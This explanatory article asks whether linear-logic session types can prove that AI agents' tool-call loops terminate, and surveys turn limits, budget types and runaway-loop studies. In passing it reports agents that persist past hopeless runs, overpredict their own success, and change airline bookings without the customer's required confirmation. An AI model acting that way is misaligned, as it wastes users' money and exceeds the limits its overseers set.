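# Can linear-logic session types certify that an AI agent's tool calls always finish?

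## What is a tool-calling protocol, and what counts as completing it?

A session type specifies which messages two programs may exchange, in what order, and which program picks the next step when there is a choice. Before a program runs, a type checker can check that it follows its session type, much as it checks that a function that takes a number never receives a string. Some session type systems take their rules from linear logic, in which a proof must use each assumption exactly once. Every program that passes the check in these systems provably stops, which is an unusually strong guarantee.

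The theorem is attractive to people who run AI agents, because agents sometimes never finish their jobs. An agent is a language model together with a program that lets it repeatedly search the web, edit files or issue refunds until a job is done. If an agent and its tools are just programs exchanging messages, perhaps a type checker could certify in advance that the exchange always ends. Whether it could depends a good deal on what "ends" means.

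### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and fills in its parameters, such as a search for "museum opening hours Sunday". An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes this surrounding system as holding the tools' code, the addresses of outside services and the credentials. The harness then adds the result to the model's next prompt, and the model writes again.

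Commercial agents also work this way. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex as a loop that uses a model to generate either tool calls or replies to the user. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, each iteration of the loop in GitHub's coding agent makes exactly one call to the model, and the model sees the whole conversation history each time.

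Harnesses differ more in how they exit the loop. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on its model Claude, a run ends when the model writes a reply without a tool call. The documentation gives an example in which Claude repairs a bug in four turns. In the third turn, Claude edits the faulty file and reruns the tests. In the fourth, it writes a sentence reporting that the tests pass, and only the absence of a tool call marks this turn as the last.

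Other harnesses require an explicit signal. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for long-lived agents, the agent ends a test session by calling a tool named finish_session. The benchmark also has learning sessions, in which the agent can talk to a user. A reply without a tool call, which ends a run in some harnesses, violates the protocol in these sessions, so the harness intercepts it and prompts the model to resend it through the proper tool.

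The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024, gives services a uniform format for describing the functions they offer and how a model may call them. A description of a search tool, for example, can require the query to be a string. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) characterises the standard as addressing what an agent can do rather than how agents should interact with each other. For the purposes of termination, a tool-calling protocol is a rule about the order of messages, such as "search at most ten times, wait for each result, then close the connection".

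### Messages, choices and duality

The theory starts from processes, which are running programs that communicate only by sending and receiving messages on channels. A session channel joins exactly two processes. *Linear Logic Propositions as Session Types* (Caires, Pfenning and Toninho) explains that actions on the channel always occur in dual pairs, so when one partner sends, the other receives. A session type describes the channel from one partner's side. Six pieces of notation are enough to write these types, with a dot meaning "and then".

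| Notation | What the party on this side does |
|---|---|
| !Query | sends a message of type Query |
| ?Result | receives a message of type Result |
| ⊕{a: S, b: T} | internal choice: picks a or b, sends that label, and continues as S or T |
| &{a: S, b: T} | external choice: waits for the other party's label, and continues as S or T |
| end | closes the session |
| rec X. S | recursion: follows S, and goes back to its start on reaching X |

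Linear logic also uses the signs ! and ?, but with different meanings. Wadler (2014), in *Propositions as sessions*, calls this "an unfortunate historical accident" and warns readers not to confuse the two uses.

The dual of a type describes the same protocol from the other partner's side. It swaps ! with ? and ⊕ with &, and keeps end and the recursion unchanged. *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice (Extended Version)* (Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas, 2021) uses a login as an example. The client sends a name and password. If the server answers with success, the client goes on to use the service; if it answers with failure, the client returns to the start and may try again. In the dual type, the server receives the name and password, then chooses which answer to send.

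When two processes follow dual types, only expected messages pass between them, and the session stops only if both have reached their end. Dual types do not prevent infinite loops, however. A server that always answers "failure" keeps the client trying to log in forever, even though both follow their types. Only the server can end this loop, so writing the client more carefully will not help.

Kohei Honda introduced session types in 1993, drawing on linear logic but without an exact correspondence to it. *Session Types as Intuitionistic Linear Propositions* (Caires and Pfenning, 2010) supplied that correspondence by reading the logic's propositions as session types, and Wadler followed in 2012 with a version for classical linear logic. The application to language-model agents is recent. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that holds an agent to a finite-state protocol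 while the agent runs. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) uses a related formalism to generate deadlock-free programs for groups of agents. Another library, *agentsparty*, borrows from session types for more than two parties but, according to its documentation, does not attempt to implement them as a type system.

One of these tools shows what the agent loop looks like as a type. The monitor *llmcontract*, a program that checks an agent's messages as they pass, comes with an example written from the harness's side:

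rec Loop. !Request.?{ToolCall.!ToolResult.Loop, FinalAnswer.end}

The harness sends a request to the model and receives either a tool call or a final answer. After a tool call, it sends back the result and starts again. (The braces after the question mark are this library's notation for an external choice.) As with the login, only the other side of the channel can end the loop, so the harness can follow this type perfectly and still loop forever if the model never produces a final answer.

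The type also rules out some of what many real agents do. It requires a new request after each tool result, so a reply containing two tool calls would violate it. The third turn of Anthropic's example contains two, one to edit the file and one to run the tests. Sikaroudi avoids a similar problem in Concordat by turning off parallel tool calls.

### The lookup protocol

A smaller example will do for most of what follows. An agent looks things up in a search tool until it has had enough. Here the agent, model and harness together, is one process and the search tool is the other. From the agent's side the protocol is

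L = rec X. ⊕{call: !Query.?Result.X, done: end}

The agent picks one of two labels. If it picks `call`, it sends a query, receives a result and returns to the same choice. If it picks `done`, the session closes. The tool follows the dual, `rec X. &{call: ?Query.!Result.X, done: end}`. It waits for a label, and on `call` it receives a query and sends a result. Here the agent decides when the session ends. The tool has no label for refusing or reporting a fault, so it has to send any error message inside an ordinary `Result`.

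Nothing in L limits the number of lookups. A bounded version needs a separate type for each number of lookups still allowed:

L_0 = ⊕{done: end}

L_(n+1) = ⊕{call: !Query.?Result.L_n, done: end}

With no lookups left, the agent must send done, the only label available. With n+1 left, it can either stop or use one, leaving n. For example, L_1 is ⊕{call: !Query.?Result.⊕{done: end}, done: end}. Each L_n is a finite expression that no longer contains rec. It gets longer as n grows, and whoever writes it must choose n before the conversation starts.

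L_n allows at most 3n + 2 messages, if every label and the signal that closes the session each count as a message. Under L_0, exactly two messages pass, the label done and the closing signal. Each lookup adds three: the label call, the query and the result. An agent that needs two lookups to find a museum's Sunday hours therefore exchanges eight messages, and no run under L_10 can exceed 32.

The exact maximum depends on each system's conventions, but these don't affect whether a bound exists. Wadler treats closing a session as an exchange in which an empty output meets an empty input. In the system of Caires and colleagues, a finished session disappears without a step, so the maximum would be 31. In the notation of Bartolo Burlò and colleagues, a label and its contents travel as a single message, so the same ten lookups come to 21.

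The difference between L and L_n matters more, because the basic logical systems have no counterpart to rec. Caires and colleagues claim that the connectives of linear logic express the essential features of "finite session disciplines". L_10 is one of these, but L, which is much closer to how people build agents, is not.

### Five meanings of "always completes"

If a vendor promises that an agent's lookups always complete, that could mean at least five things, and an agent can satisfy some of them but not others.

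Completing the protocol could mean that no run goes on forever, which is termination in the strict sense. *Linear Logical Relations for Session-Based Concurrency* (Pérez, Caires and colleagues, 2012) defines a process as terminating if there is no infinite reduction path from it, where a reduction is one step of computation or communication. An agent that follows L can easily fail this, even though every message is legal. For example, it searches for the museum's hours, gets a page about a museum of the same name in another city, and keeps rewording the query and getting the same page.

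Requiring that a way to finish always exists is weaker than requiring that the agent finishes. *Session Type State Spaces Form Lattices* (Caldeira, 2026) requires a path to the end from every state of a protocol, and lists this requirement under the name "Termination". A simplified type for sending email meets it. The client either sends another message or quits, so the type has the same shape as L. Concordat checks for the same thing when a developer defines a protocol. L passes because the agent can always pick done after the current result arrives, even though the agent with the wrong museum never picks it.

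A promise of completion might instead rule out deadlock, in which the system gets stuck with messages still owed. Say the agent has sent its query and is waiting for a result, while the search tool, recently updated, is waiting for an access token before it will search. Neither moves again. Oddly enough this satisfies termination, because a system in which nothing happens has no infinite run. (The rewording agent is the opposite case: never stuck, and never finished.)

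Deadlocks are harder to spot with more than two parties. Bollig and colleagues describe a workflow in which a coordinating agent needs a reviewer's critique before it takes an executor's result. If each agent handles whichever message arrives first, a fast executor can deliver before the reviewer has picked up the plan. The coordinator then takes the result too early, and the run has no valid continuation, even though each agent may have done its own part competently.

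Someone who pays for the agent probably means a third thing by finishing, that the conversation reaches the end of the protocol. Completion in this sense contrasts with truncation, where a limit cuts the run off. According to Anthropic's documentation, a two-turn cap on the four-turn repair would have stopped the run before the edit. A run that hits its cap ends with an error status and no final response, so this one would have ended with the bug unfixed. Harnesses tend to record whether a run was completed or truncated. Concordat, for example, gives every run one of six statuses, and three of them (max_tokens, out_of_budget and max_turns) mark runs that hit a limit.

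L_10 blurs this distinction a little. An agent that has used its ten lookups must send done whether or not it has found the opening hours. The bound forces the agent to stop, as a turn limit would, but the exchange still counts as complete because both sides reach end and the tool receives a proper close.

A limit of 32 messages does not limit elapsed time. If the search service takes forty minutes to return each result, an agent can follow L_10 exactly and still not deliver the museum's Sunday hours until Monday. The test sessions of *Ask Now, Use Later* have separate limits on steps and elapsed time, which is sensible because neither limit implies the other.

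Last, the user may take "completes" to mean that the agent did what they asked. L does not require this. An agent that picks done as its first move completes the protocol in two messages without looking anything up. In Sikaroudi's experiments with a simulated airline, the protocol forbade any change to a booking until the customer had said yes. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the model, the Concordat agent made no unconfirmed change in 128 runs but failed the customer's task in 23 of them. An agent can also do the task while breaking the protocol. In one set of runs, the unrestrained agent changed bookings without confirmation in 13 tasks, and the benchmark gave it full marks for 8 of those because the final bookings were correct.

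The theorem from linear logic concerns termination and deadlock freedom. Pérez and colleagues prove that well-typed processes always terminate, and restate the earlier result that a closed system of such processes never gets stuck. Gollamudi, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) have since used the proof assistant Coq to check a proof of termination, in *A Semantic Logical Relation for Termination of Intuitionistic Linear Logic Session Types*. The other three meanings of completion require more than this theorem.

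Completion requires less than meeting a deadline or succeeding at the task. If every process in a closed system has passed the type checker and nothing outside can interrupt them, a run cannot continue forever or stop while a message is still due, so it must reach the end of the protocol. Deployed agents fail the first condition because the model has not been type-checked, and they usually fail the second because the harness has a limit that can cut the conversation off partway. Guaranteeing a deadline also requires an assumption about how long each message takes to arrive. Task success requires someone to judge what the messages contain, because a type like L does not distinguish one Result from another.

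## Why do deployed agents fail to stop, and what does a limit on turns guarantee?

Harnesses cut agents off because an agent without a limit can run for a very long time. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) retells the story of a four-agent research system in which two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification in late 2025. The exchange went on for eleven days, and the team found out from a $47,000 bill.

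Agents often stop before they reach a limit. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with generous budgets. On one benchmark, AutoLab, the agent itself stopped in 65.6% of runs, at a median of 32% of the budget. How often a limit ends a run depends heavily on the model. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robotics benchmark, allows 150 decisions per episode and also caps simulated time. In one setting, these two limits ended 4 of 450 episodes for Gemini-4-Argon, 52 for GPT-6 Astra and 210 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

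Models also tend to notice too late that a run is hopeless. In *BAGEN* (2026), models had to predict partway through a run whether they could still finish within budget. On runs that later failed, they predicted success more than 70% of the time, even after using 60% of the budget. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses the term "over-persistence" for coding agents that continue after the evidence shows they need outside help. A turn limit ends such runs, but it doesn't help with agents that give up too early.

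### Loops without a bound

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in agents' source code. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly or "state-growing" actions without an effective bound. A typical path runs from the model's reply to a tool and back into the next prompt, and the state that grows is usually the message history. The word "infinite" slightly overstates the problem, because a loop counts as a failure if nothing in the code forces it to stop, even if it has stopped by itself in every run.

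One of their examples comes from a project called bisheng, where a function lets a model search the web. It works like this:

1. The function sends the messages to the model and reads the reason the model gives for finishing its reply.
2. If the model has asked for a web search, the function adds the model's reply and a tool message to the history.
3. If the finishing reason was "tool_calls", the function goes back to the first step and sends the longer history.

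The function returns only when a reply from the model contains no tool calls, as in the agent loop from the previous section. Its `break` exits only the inner loop over the tool calls in a single reply. If the first tool call in a reply is not a web search, the function adds nothing to the history and sends the same messages again.

Hou and colleagues built a tool, IAL-SCAN, that finds such loops without running the code. It translates projects from eight agent frameworks into a common set of facts about model calls, tool calls, loops, state updates and limits. It connects these facts in a graph and searches for cycles that can reach something costly. For each cycle, it identifies what determines whether the cycle repeats, such as a fixed counter, the model's output or an error from a tool.

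Last, IAL-SCAN checks whether a limit covers the cycle. A limit counts only if it constrains the repeated path itself. The path is uncovered if the limit is missing, disabled or bypassed, or if the exit depends on the model, as in bisheng. A framework's default limit counts if it applies to that path.

The tool found 340 candidate loops in 6,549 Python repositories, and a language model filtered these down to 74. Two members of Hou's team read each of the 74, and the team confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

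| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a bound | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a bound | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop without a bound | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through a runner, delegated agent or evaluator | 5 | 4 |

All 68 cases lacked a strong bound. The other root causes overlap. Tools controlled the retries in 28 cases, the model controlled termination in 26, and an exit was missing in 23. For example, a planner in the LiteRAG project keeps prompting the model for a plan until one parses, and it silently discards the parser's errors. When an assistant published by NVIDIA gets an empty reply, it adds "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and tries again until the reply isn't empty.

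IAL-SCAN found 68 failures but missed at least seven others, which were confirmed by checking alerts from two other methods. Nobody has read the remaining code by hand, so 47 out of 6,549 doesn't establish that fewer than 1% of agents have this problem. The filtering step also varied between runs, with two repeats keeping 64 and 60 of the 68. These figures count code that could loop, not how often agents actually get stuck. They would exclude an agent that rewords the same query until it hits a limit of 1,000 turns.

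### What a limit of n steps proves

The obvious repair is to put a number on the loop. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, works out what this guarantees, using a small typed programming language for agents. A model call in λ_A is a function from text to text. A loop has the form fix_n e, where n is the limit and e is the body of the loop. The body receives two things: the current state x, and a function s that it can call to go round again. Two rules describe how the loop runs:

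fix_0 e v → v

fix_n e v → e (fix_(n−1) e) v, for n > 0

Each use of the second rule, called an unfolding, runs the body once and passes it a version of the loop with one less step available. When no steps remain, the first rule returns the current state. The lookup agent fits this pattern. Its body queries the model, then calls s with the search result added if the model requests another lookup, or returns x if the model is done.

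Liu claims that the loop fix_n e v stops after at most n unfoldings if every model and tool call returns. Calls that never return need separate treatment. A second theorem bounds the cost at n times the price of the most expensive call. With a limit of 20 steps and a model that costs $0.01 per call, Liu calculates that the agent will cost at most $0.20, a limit known before it runs.

The proof is by induction on n. A loop with no steps left unfolds zero times. A loop with n steps unfolds once and then runs the remaining loop, which unfolds at most n − 1 times, for a total of at most n. This works only if the body runs the remaining loop at most once. The proof includes no argument for this condition, only the statement that s "can be called at most once per unfolding".

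Liu's typing rule doesn't enforce this. It requires the body to have type (τ → τ) → (τ → τ), so that it takes a function from states to states and returns another one. Consider the body

D = λs.λx. s (s x)

With text as the state, x is text, so s x is text and s (s x) is text too. D therefore has the required type, but it calls s twice. With a limit of 2, the loop runs as follows:

fix_2 D v → fix_1 D (fix_1 D v)

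That is one unfolding, and each of the two copies of fix_1 D must still unfold once, which makes three. If U(n) is the number of unfoldings with limit n, then U(0) = 0 and U(n) = 1 + 2U(n−1), so U(n) = 2^n − 1. For n = 20 this is 1,048,575 unfoldings, but the theorem's bound is 20.

D is harmless because it only returns its input. But the body λs.λx. s (s (m x)), where m is a model call, has the same type and makes one model call per unfolding. At $0.01 per call, a run with a limit of 20 can cost $10,485.75. At one second per call, the fast end of the range Liu considers typical, that run takes twelve days, a day longer than the run that led to the $47,000 bill.

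The loop with D still stops, and n still limits how deeply the calls can nest. The bound of n does hold for the standard agent loop, in which each branch calls s at most once. But a type checker that accepts both bodies can't certify that bound. Liu also sketches a richer type system that would record which model calls an agent can make, but it would undercount D in the same way, because it assigns fix_n the effects of its body repeated n times.

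(The cost bound has a smaller problem as well. Its proof allows one model or tool call per unfolding, although an ordinary step makes one of each. When Liu compares the bound with real runs, the prediction for a 20-step research agent is 40 calls. The agent made 15.)

The theorem holds if s has an affine type, which means that the body may use s at most once on any path through the code. The body also can't copy s, or put it inside an inner loop or a function that might run more than once. The checker then rejects D, because s (s x) uses s twice. It also rejects λs.λx. fix_2 (λt.λy. t (s y)) x, where s appears only once but inside an inner loop that runs twice.

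With this rule, each unfolding can start the remaining loop at most once. So U(n) ≤ 1 + U(n−1), and since U(0) = 0, U(n) ≤ n. The lookup agent still passes, because its two branches are alternatives and only one of them calls s. A strictly linear type would reject the agent, since the `done` branch never uses s.

### Budgets that cannot be spent twice

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) applies the same kind of type to money. Khan first collected 63 confirmed incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, from public bug reports in 21 projects between 2023 and 2026. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, and another spent $235 in four days on Anthropic's coding agent. The catalogue shows that such overruns keep happening, but not how common they are, because Khan searched for terms like "runaway" and "infinite loop".

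Retry loops are the largest group in Khan's wider catalogue, with 27 of 110 entries, though two raters often disagreed about which group an entry belonged to. An agent can also use too many tokens without looping. In one entry, a single model call used up to two million tokens, and a turn limit would have counted it as one turn.

Khan's remedy is a type called Budget in the programming language Rust. In Rust, passing a value to a function normally moves it, and the compiler rejects any later attempt to use the original. To pay for a call, a program passes its Budget to a function called spend, which returns a receipt and a new Budget with less money in it. Code that tries to spend the old Budget again doesn't compile. A program can't copy a Budget either. To share money between two agents, it has to use split, which consumes one Budget and returns two that add up to the original. Khan chose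 an affine type over a linear one because it allows a program to lose a Budget, which only leaves money unspent.

In one experiment, three agents running at once shared a cap of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and each made a call costing 23. In all 30 trials of a careless Python version, all three agents checked the budget before any had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69 units. A Python version with a proper lock never overspent. Khan translated the careless version into Rust in three ways, and none compiled.

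The Rust version that did compile split the cap into three budgets of 20. Each budget was smaller than the 31 units the program set aside for each call, so it blocked all three agents and spent nothing. With a cap of 100, all three ran and stayed within it. So the type catches a mistake that a careful programmer would have avoided anyway. Khan found that a four-line Python counter kept a single agent within the cap just as well.

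The type protects only the bookkeeping. The promise that the bill stays under the cap depends on arithmetic done while the agent runs, and on several assumptions that no type checker can verify:

- The program's estimate is at least as high as the number of input tokens the provider bills for.
- The provider respects the limit on output tokens. This fails for reasoning models, which also bill for hidden reasoning.
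- The provider reports its charges truthfully and doesn't change its prices during the session.
- The amounts are small enough not to overflow the numbers that store them.

Khan also leaves open whether compilation preserves the source code's properties. If the assumptions hold and every call costs at least some minimum amount c, a budget of B allows at most B/c calls, so a spending cap can also serve as a proof that the loop ends.

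Ye and Tan enforce budgets entirely at run time. Their agent contract has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and termination conditions. An active contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated, which distinguishes a completed run from one that a limit cut off. When an agent delegates work, the total of the budgets it hands out may not exceed its own.

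Their monitor counts a call's tokens only after the call returns, so it can't stop a single call from exceeding the budget. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. Contracts still reduced average use on 70 coding problems, from 34,606 tokens with no token limit and up to six rounds of revision to 3,461 with a token budget and at most three rounds. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

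The affine rule on loops is stricter than it needs to be, and could also be relaxed by dividing the budget. An agent might reasonably split a task in two and call itself on each half, but the rule forbids this. If the agent also had to split its remaining n − 1 steps between the two calls, the total would stay within n.

### Truncated runs and limits on the wrong loop

A correct bound still doesn't tell the user what state the work is in when it applies. In λ_A, a loop that runs out of steps returns its current state, and so does a loop whose model has decided to finish. Both results are text, so the type can't distinguish a completed run from a truncated one. (Liu's overview treats a loop with zero steps as an error, but the formal rule returns the input unchanged.)

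Liu also built a checker that tries to predict such truncation from agents' configuration files. It flagged at least one error in 786 of 835 configurations from GitHub (94.1%), but only 27 of the 50 errors that Liu inspected by hand were real, a precision of 54%. In the other 23, the project supplied the missing piece outside the configuration file, usually in its Python code. When the checker could read that code too, precision rose to 96% on the same sample and 100% on a sample of 175.

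For termination, the checker looked for a tool that lets the agent finish, and 483 configurations didn't list one. In 300 of these, the framework handles the ending. Another 95 have a step limit but no declared way to finish, so in Liu's analysis they end by forced truncation. The remaining 88 have neither a step limit nor a declared way to finish.

According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, exceeding the turn limit raises an error, meaning the agent couldn't complete its task. Developers can replace the error with a fallback message such as "I couldn't finish within the turn limit." This is friendlier to the user, but any program that reads the output must then recognise the message as a failure. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, describes a worse case, in which an agent seemed to have done some of the work but its developer couldn't retrieve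 the last tool result.

The effect of a limit also depends on where in the loop the harness checks it. Strands Agents, another framework, checks it at the start of each iteration, according to its *strands.types.agent* documentation. Tools that the model has already requested therefore run to completion first, and the developer can resume the conversation later. This avoids abandoning a lookup between the query and its result, but the agent can still stop between two steps that belong together, such as issuing a refund and telling the customer about it.

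The guarantee also depends on what the limit counts. Suppose the lookup agent follows L_10, so it can make at most ten lookups, and a second agent sends back any answer that cites no source. Each attempt stays within 32 messages, but nothing limits the number of attempts. IAL-SCAN treats this kind of loop as uncovered, because a limit on the inner agent's turns doesn't limit the outer loop.

Framework limits can leave the same gap. The caps in Strands Agents apply to a single invocation, so the counters restart when a program reuses the agent. Anthropic's toolkit sets no limit by default, and its turn count restarts when it begins processing a queued message. The spending total carries over, but it can exceed the cap by the cost of one response plus whatever any subagents spend before they stop.

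The limit may count something other than turns. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, nirgi asked about the limit in LangGraph, a framework that runs agents as graphs of steps. The reply was that it counts "supersteps", or rounds of executing the graph, and that it isn't an agent setting. According to LangChain's documentation, a complex graph may reach the default limit without an infinite loop, in which case the developer can raise it.

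Turn limits are also a poor substitute for spending limits. Khan ran a retry task with a two-cent spending cap under the step limits of three popular frameworks, set at 20, 5 and 4. All three overspent in all 30 trials, though the model ran at its most deterministic setting, so the trials are nearly repeats of one another. When loops are nested, their limits multiply. An agent allowed 20 turns, inside a checker allowed 5 attempts, inside a retry rule allowed 3, can take 300 turns without exceeding any limit.

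## How does a proof in linear logic describe a conversation between programs?

An affine type is enough for a budget but not for a channel, because a program that drops its end of a channel leaves the program at the other end waiting for a message that never comes. Channels therefore need a linear type, which forbids dropping as well as copying. The rules for linear types come from linear logic.

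Jean-Yves Girard introduced linear logic in 1987. In ordinary logic, an assumption is a fact, and a proof can use it twice or not at all. In linear logic, an assumption is a resource that a proof ordinarily must use exactly once. Suppose one credit buys one web search. From "there is a credit" and "a credit gives a result", we can conclude in ordinary logic that there is a result and still a credit, because using a fact doesn't make it false. We can't conclude this in linear logic, because the proof has spent its only credit. We also can't get from two credits to a single result, because one credit would be left over.

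When using an assumption consumes it, "and" can mean two things. Two credits buy a web search and an image search, and linear logic writes this "and" as ⊗. One credit can buy a web search and can also buy an image search, but the buyer has to pick one. This weaker "and" is written &. If the shop picks instead, the buyer gets one or the other, which is written ⊕. Linear implication, A ⊸ B, uses up one A to produce one B. !A is an unlimited supply of A.

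### Propositions as protocols

The Curry-Howard correspondence, a much older discovery about ordinary logic, matches propositions with types and proofs with programs. A proof that A implies B is a function from A to B, and simplifying the proof amounts to running the function. In Wadler's version for communicating programs, a proposition is a session type, a proof is a process, and eliminating a cut is communication.

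Each channel has a provider, whose side the type describes, and a client at the other end. Das and Pfenning (2022), in *Rast*, a programming language built on this logic, list what each of them does. With the reusable service ! added, the list looks like this:

| Proposition | The provider | The client |
|---|---|---|
| A ⊗ B | sends a channel of type A, then continues as B | receives it |
| A ⊸ B | receives a channel of type A, then continues as B | sends it |
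| ⊕{a: A, b: B} | chooses a or b, and continues as A or B | waits for the label |
| &{a: A, b: B} | offers both, and waits for the label | chooses |
| 1 | closes the channel | waits for it to close |
| !A | offers a session of type A any number of times | starts as many sessions as it likes, or none |

In linear logic, the earlier notation !Query.S becomes Query ⊗ S, ?Result.S becomes Result ⊸ S, and end becomes 1. The ! in the last row is the linear-logic operator, not the send symbol in !Query.S.

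In 1994, Samson Abramsky, and separately Gianluigi Bellin and Philip Scott, read A ⊗ B as a channel that sends a pair of new channels. In Caires and Pfenning's later reading, shown in the first row, the provider sends only the A and then continues on the same channel as B, so the channel's type changes as the conversation proceeds. Wadler suspects that this reading took 16 years to find because it looks lopsided. In logic, A ⊗ B and B ⊗ A imply each other, but "send A, then act as B" and "send B, then act as A" are different protocols. The proof that one implies the other is a process that accepts the session in one order and offers it in the other.

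### The typing rules

The type checker works with statements of this form:

x_1 : A_1, …, x_n : A_n ⊢ P :: (z : C)

The statement means that process P provides a session of type C on channel z and uses channels x_1 to x_n, which follow the types A_1 to A_n. *Comparing Session Type Systems derived from Linear Logic* (van den Heuvel and Pérez, 2024) calls this a rely-guarantee reading, because P relies on the channels to the left of ⊢ to guarantee the one on the right. Below, Δ and Δ' stand for lists of channels with their types, and a dot stands for an empty list.

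A right rule (R) defines how to provide a type, and a left rule (L) defines how to use one. In each row, if the checker has accepted what is in the middle column, it also accepts what is in the last column.

| Rule | If | then |
|---|---|---|
| ⊗R | Δ ⊢ P :: (y : A) and Δ' ⊢ Q :: (x : B) | Δ, Δ' ⊢ x[y].(P ∥ Q) :: (x : A ⊗ B) |
| ⊗L | Δ, y : A, x : B ⊢ R :: (z : C) | Δ, x : A ⊗ B ⊢ x(y).R :: (z : C) |
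| ⊕R | Δ ⊢ P :: (x : A_k) | Δ ⊢ x.k; P :: (x : ⊕{ℓ: A_ℓ}) |
| ⊕L | Δ, x : A_ℓ ⊢ Q_ℓ :: (z : C), for every label ℓ | Δ, x : ⊕{ℓ: A_ℓ} ⊢ case x {ℓ ⇒ Q_ℓ} :: (z : C) |
| 1R | (no condition) | · ⊢ close x :: (x : 1) |
| 1L | Δ ⊢ Q :: (z : C) | Δ, x : 1 ⊢ wait x; Q :: (z : C) |
| cut | Δ ⊢ P :: (x : A) and Δ', x : A ⊢ Q :: (z : C) | Δ, Δ' ⊢ νx.(P ∥ Q) :: (z : C) |

The processes in the last column work as follows:

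- x[y].(P ∥ Q) makes a new channel y and sends it along x. Then P and Q run side by side, with P answering on y and Q carrying on with x.
- x(y).R receives a channel along x, calls it y, and continues as R.
- x.k; P sends the label k and continues as P. On the other side, case x waits for a label and continues with the matching branch.
- close x sends the closing signal and stops. wait x; Q waits for that signal and continues as Q.
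- νx.(P ∥ Q) runs P and Q side by side, joined by a private channel x.

The rules for ⊸ are those for ⊗ with the roles swapped, so the provider receives and the client sends.

The ⊗R and cut rules divide a process's channels between P and Q, because both will run and they can't share a channel. The ⊕L rule gives every branch all the channels, because only one branch will run and it has to handle all of them.

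In logic, the cut rule lets mathematicians use lemmas. P is a proof of the lemma A, Q is a proof of the theorem C that assumes A, and cut combines them into a proof of C. Lemmas are dispensable in principle, since one can always replace each use of a lemma with its proof. Doing this step by step is called cut elimination, and here each step delivers a message.

### One lookup from start to finish

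The bounded lookup protocol now becomes

L_0 = ⊕{done: 1}

L_(n+1) = ⊕{call: Query ⊗ (Result ⊸ L_n), done: 1}

The agent is the provider, which sounds odd, since people usually think of the search tool as the service. "Provider" only means the party whose side the type describes. (In Rast, a programmer can attach a number to a type, as Das and Pfenning do for a queue that records its own length, so with recursion one definition could cover every L_n.)

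The connective ⊗ sends channels, not text, so a query is a channel to a small process that holds the query. In an example about a shop, Caires and colleagues simplify by giving product names and card numbers the type 1. If Query and Result are also set to 1, neither carries any data, and reading one just means waiting for its channel to close. An extension of their system has proper data types.

Here is an agent that makes one lookup and finishes, and a tool that serves it:

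Agent = x.call; x[q].(close q ∥ x(r). wait r; D), where D = x.done; close x

Tool = case x {call ⇒ x(q). wait q; x[r].(close r ∥ E), done ⇒ wait x; close z}, where E = case x {done ⇒ wait x; close z}

The checker can type the agent from the inside out:

1. close x provides 1, by 1R.
2. D sends done first, so it provides L_0, by ⊕R.
3. wait r; D still provides L_0, but it now also uses a channel r of type Result, by 1L.
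4. x(r). wait r; D receives that channel first, so it provides Result ⊸ L_0, by ⊸R.
5. close q provides Query, so x[q].(close q ∥ …) provides Query ⊗ (Result ⊸ L_0), by ⊗R.
6. Adding the label call gives L_1, by ⊕R.

The tool uses x and provides a channel z of type 1, on which it reports to whoever started it that it has finished. The checker goes through the tool in the same way and has to accept both branches, although this agent only ever takes one. The cut rule then joins the two:

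· ⊢ νx.(Agent ∥ Tool) :: (z : 1)

To run the system, one looks for a cut where the provider is about to act on the channel and the client is about to respond, and applies one of these reductions:

νx.(x.k; P ∥ case x {ℓ ⇒ Q_ℓ}) → νx.(P ∥ Q_k)

νx.(x[y].(P ∥ Q) ∥ x(y).R) → νy.(P ∥ νx.(Q ∥ R))

νx.(close x ∥ wait x; Q) → Q

The middle reduction shows best why this is also a step in a proof. Before it, there is one cut at A ⊗ B, where one part of the proof establishes A ⊗ B as a lemma and another part takes it apart. After it, there are two cuts, one at A and one at B, and the proof no longer builds the combined lemma. As a computation, the same step sends y along x. In the matching reduction for ⊸, the client sends.

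For the lookup, the reductions go like this:

| Message | System afterwards | Type of x |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | νx.(Agent ∥ Tool) | L_1 |
| label call | νx.(x[q].(close q ∥ x(r). wait r; D) ∥ x(q). wait q; x[r].(close r ∥ E)) | Query ⊗ (Result ⊸ L_0) |
| query | νq.(close q ∥ νx.(x(r). wait r; D ∥ wait q; x[r].(close r ∥ E))) | Result ⊸ L_0 |
| q closes | νx.(x(r). wait r; D ∥ x[r].(close r ∥ E)) | Result ⊸ L_0 |
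| result | νr.(close r ∥ νx.(wait r; D ∥ E)) | L_0 |
| r closes | νx.(D ∥ E) | L_0 |
| label done | νx.(close x ∥ wait x; close z) | 1 |
| closing signal | close z | (x is gone) |

(Before q or r can close, one has to regroup the two cuts so that the matching processes stand next to each other. This changes how the system looks on paper and doesn't count as a step.)

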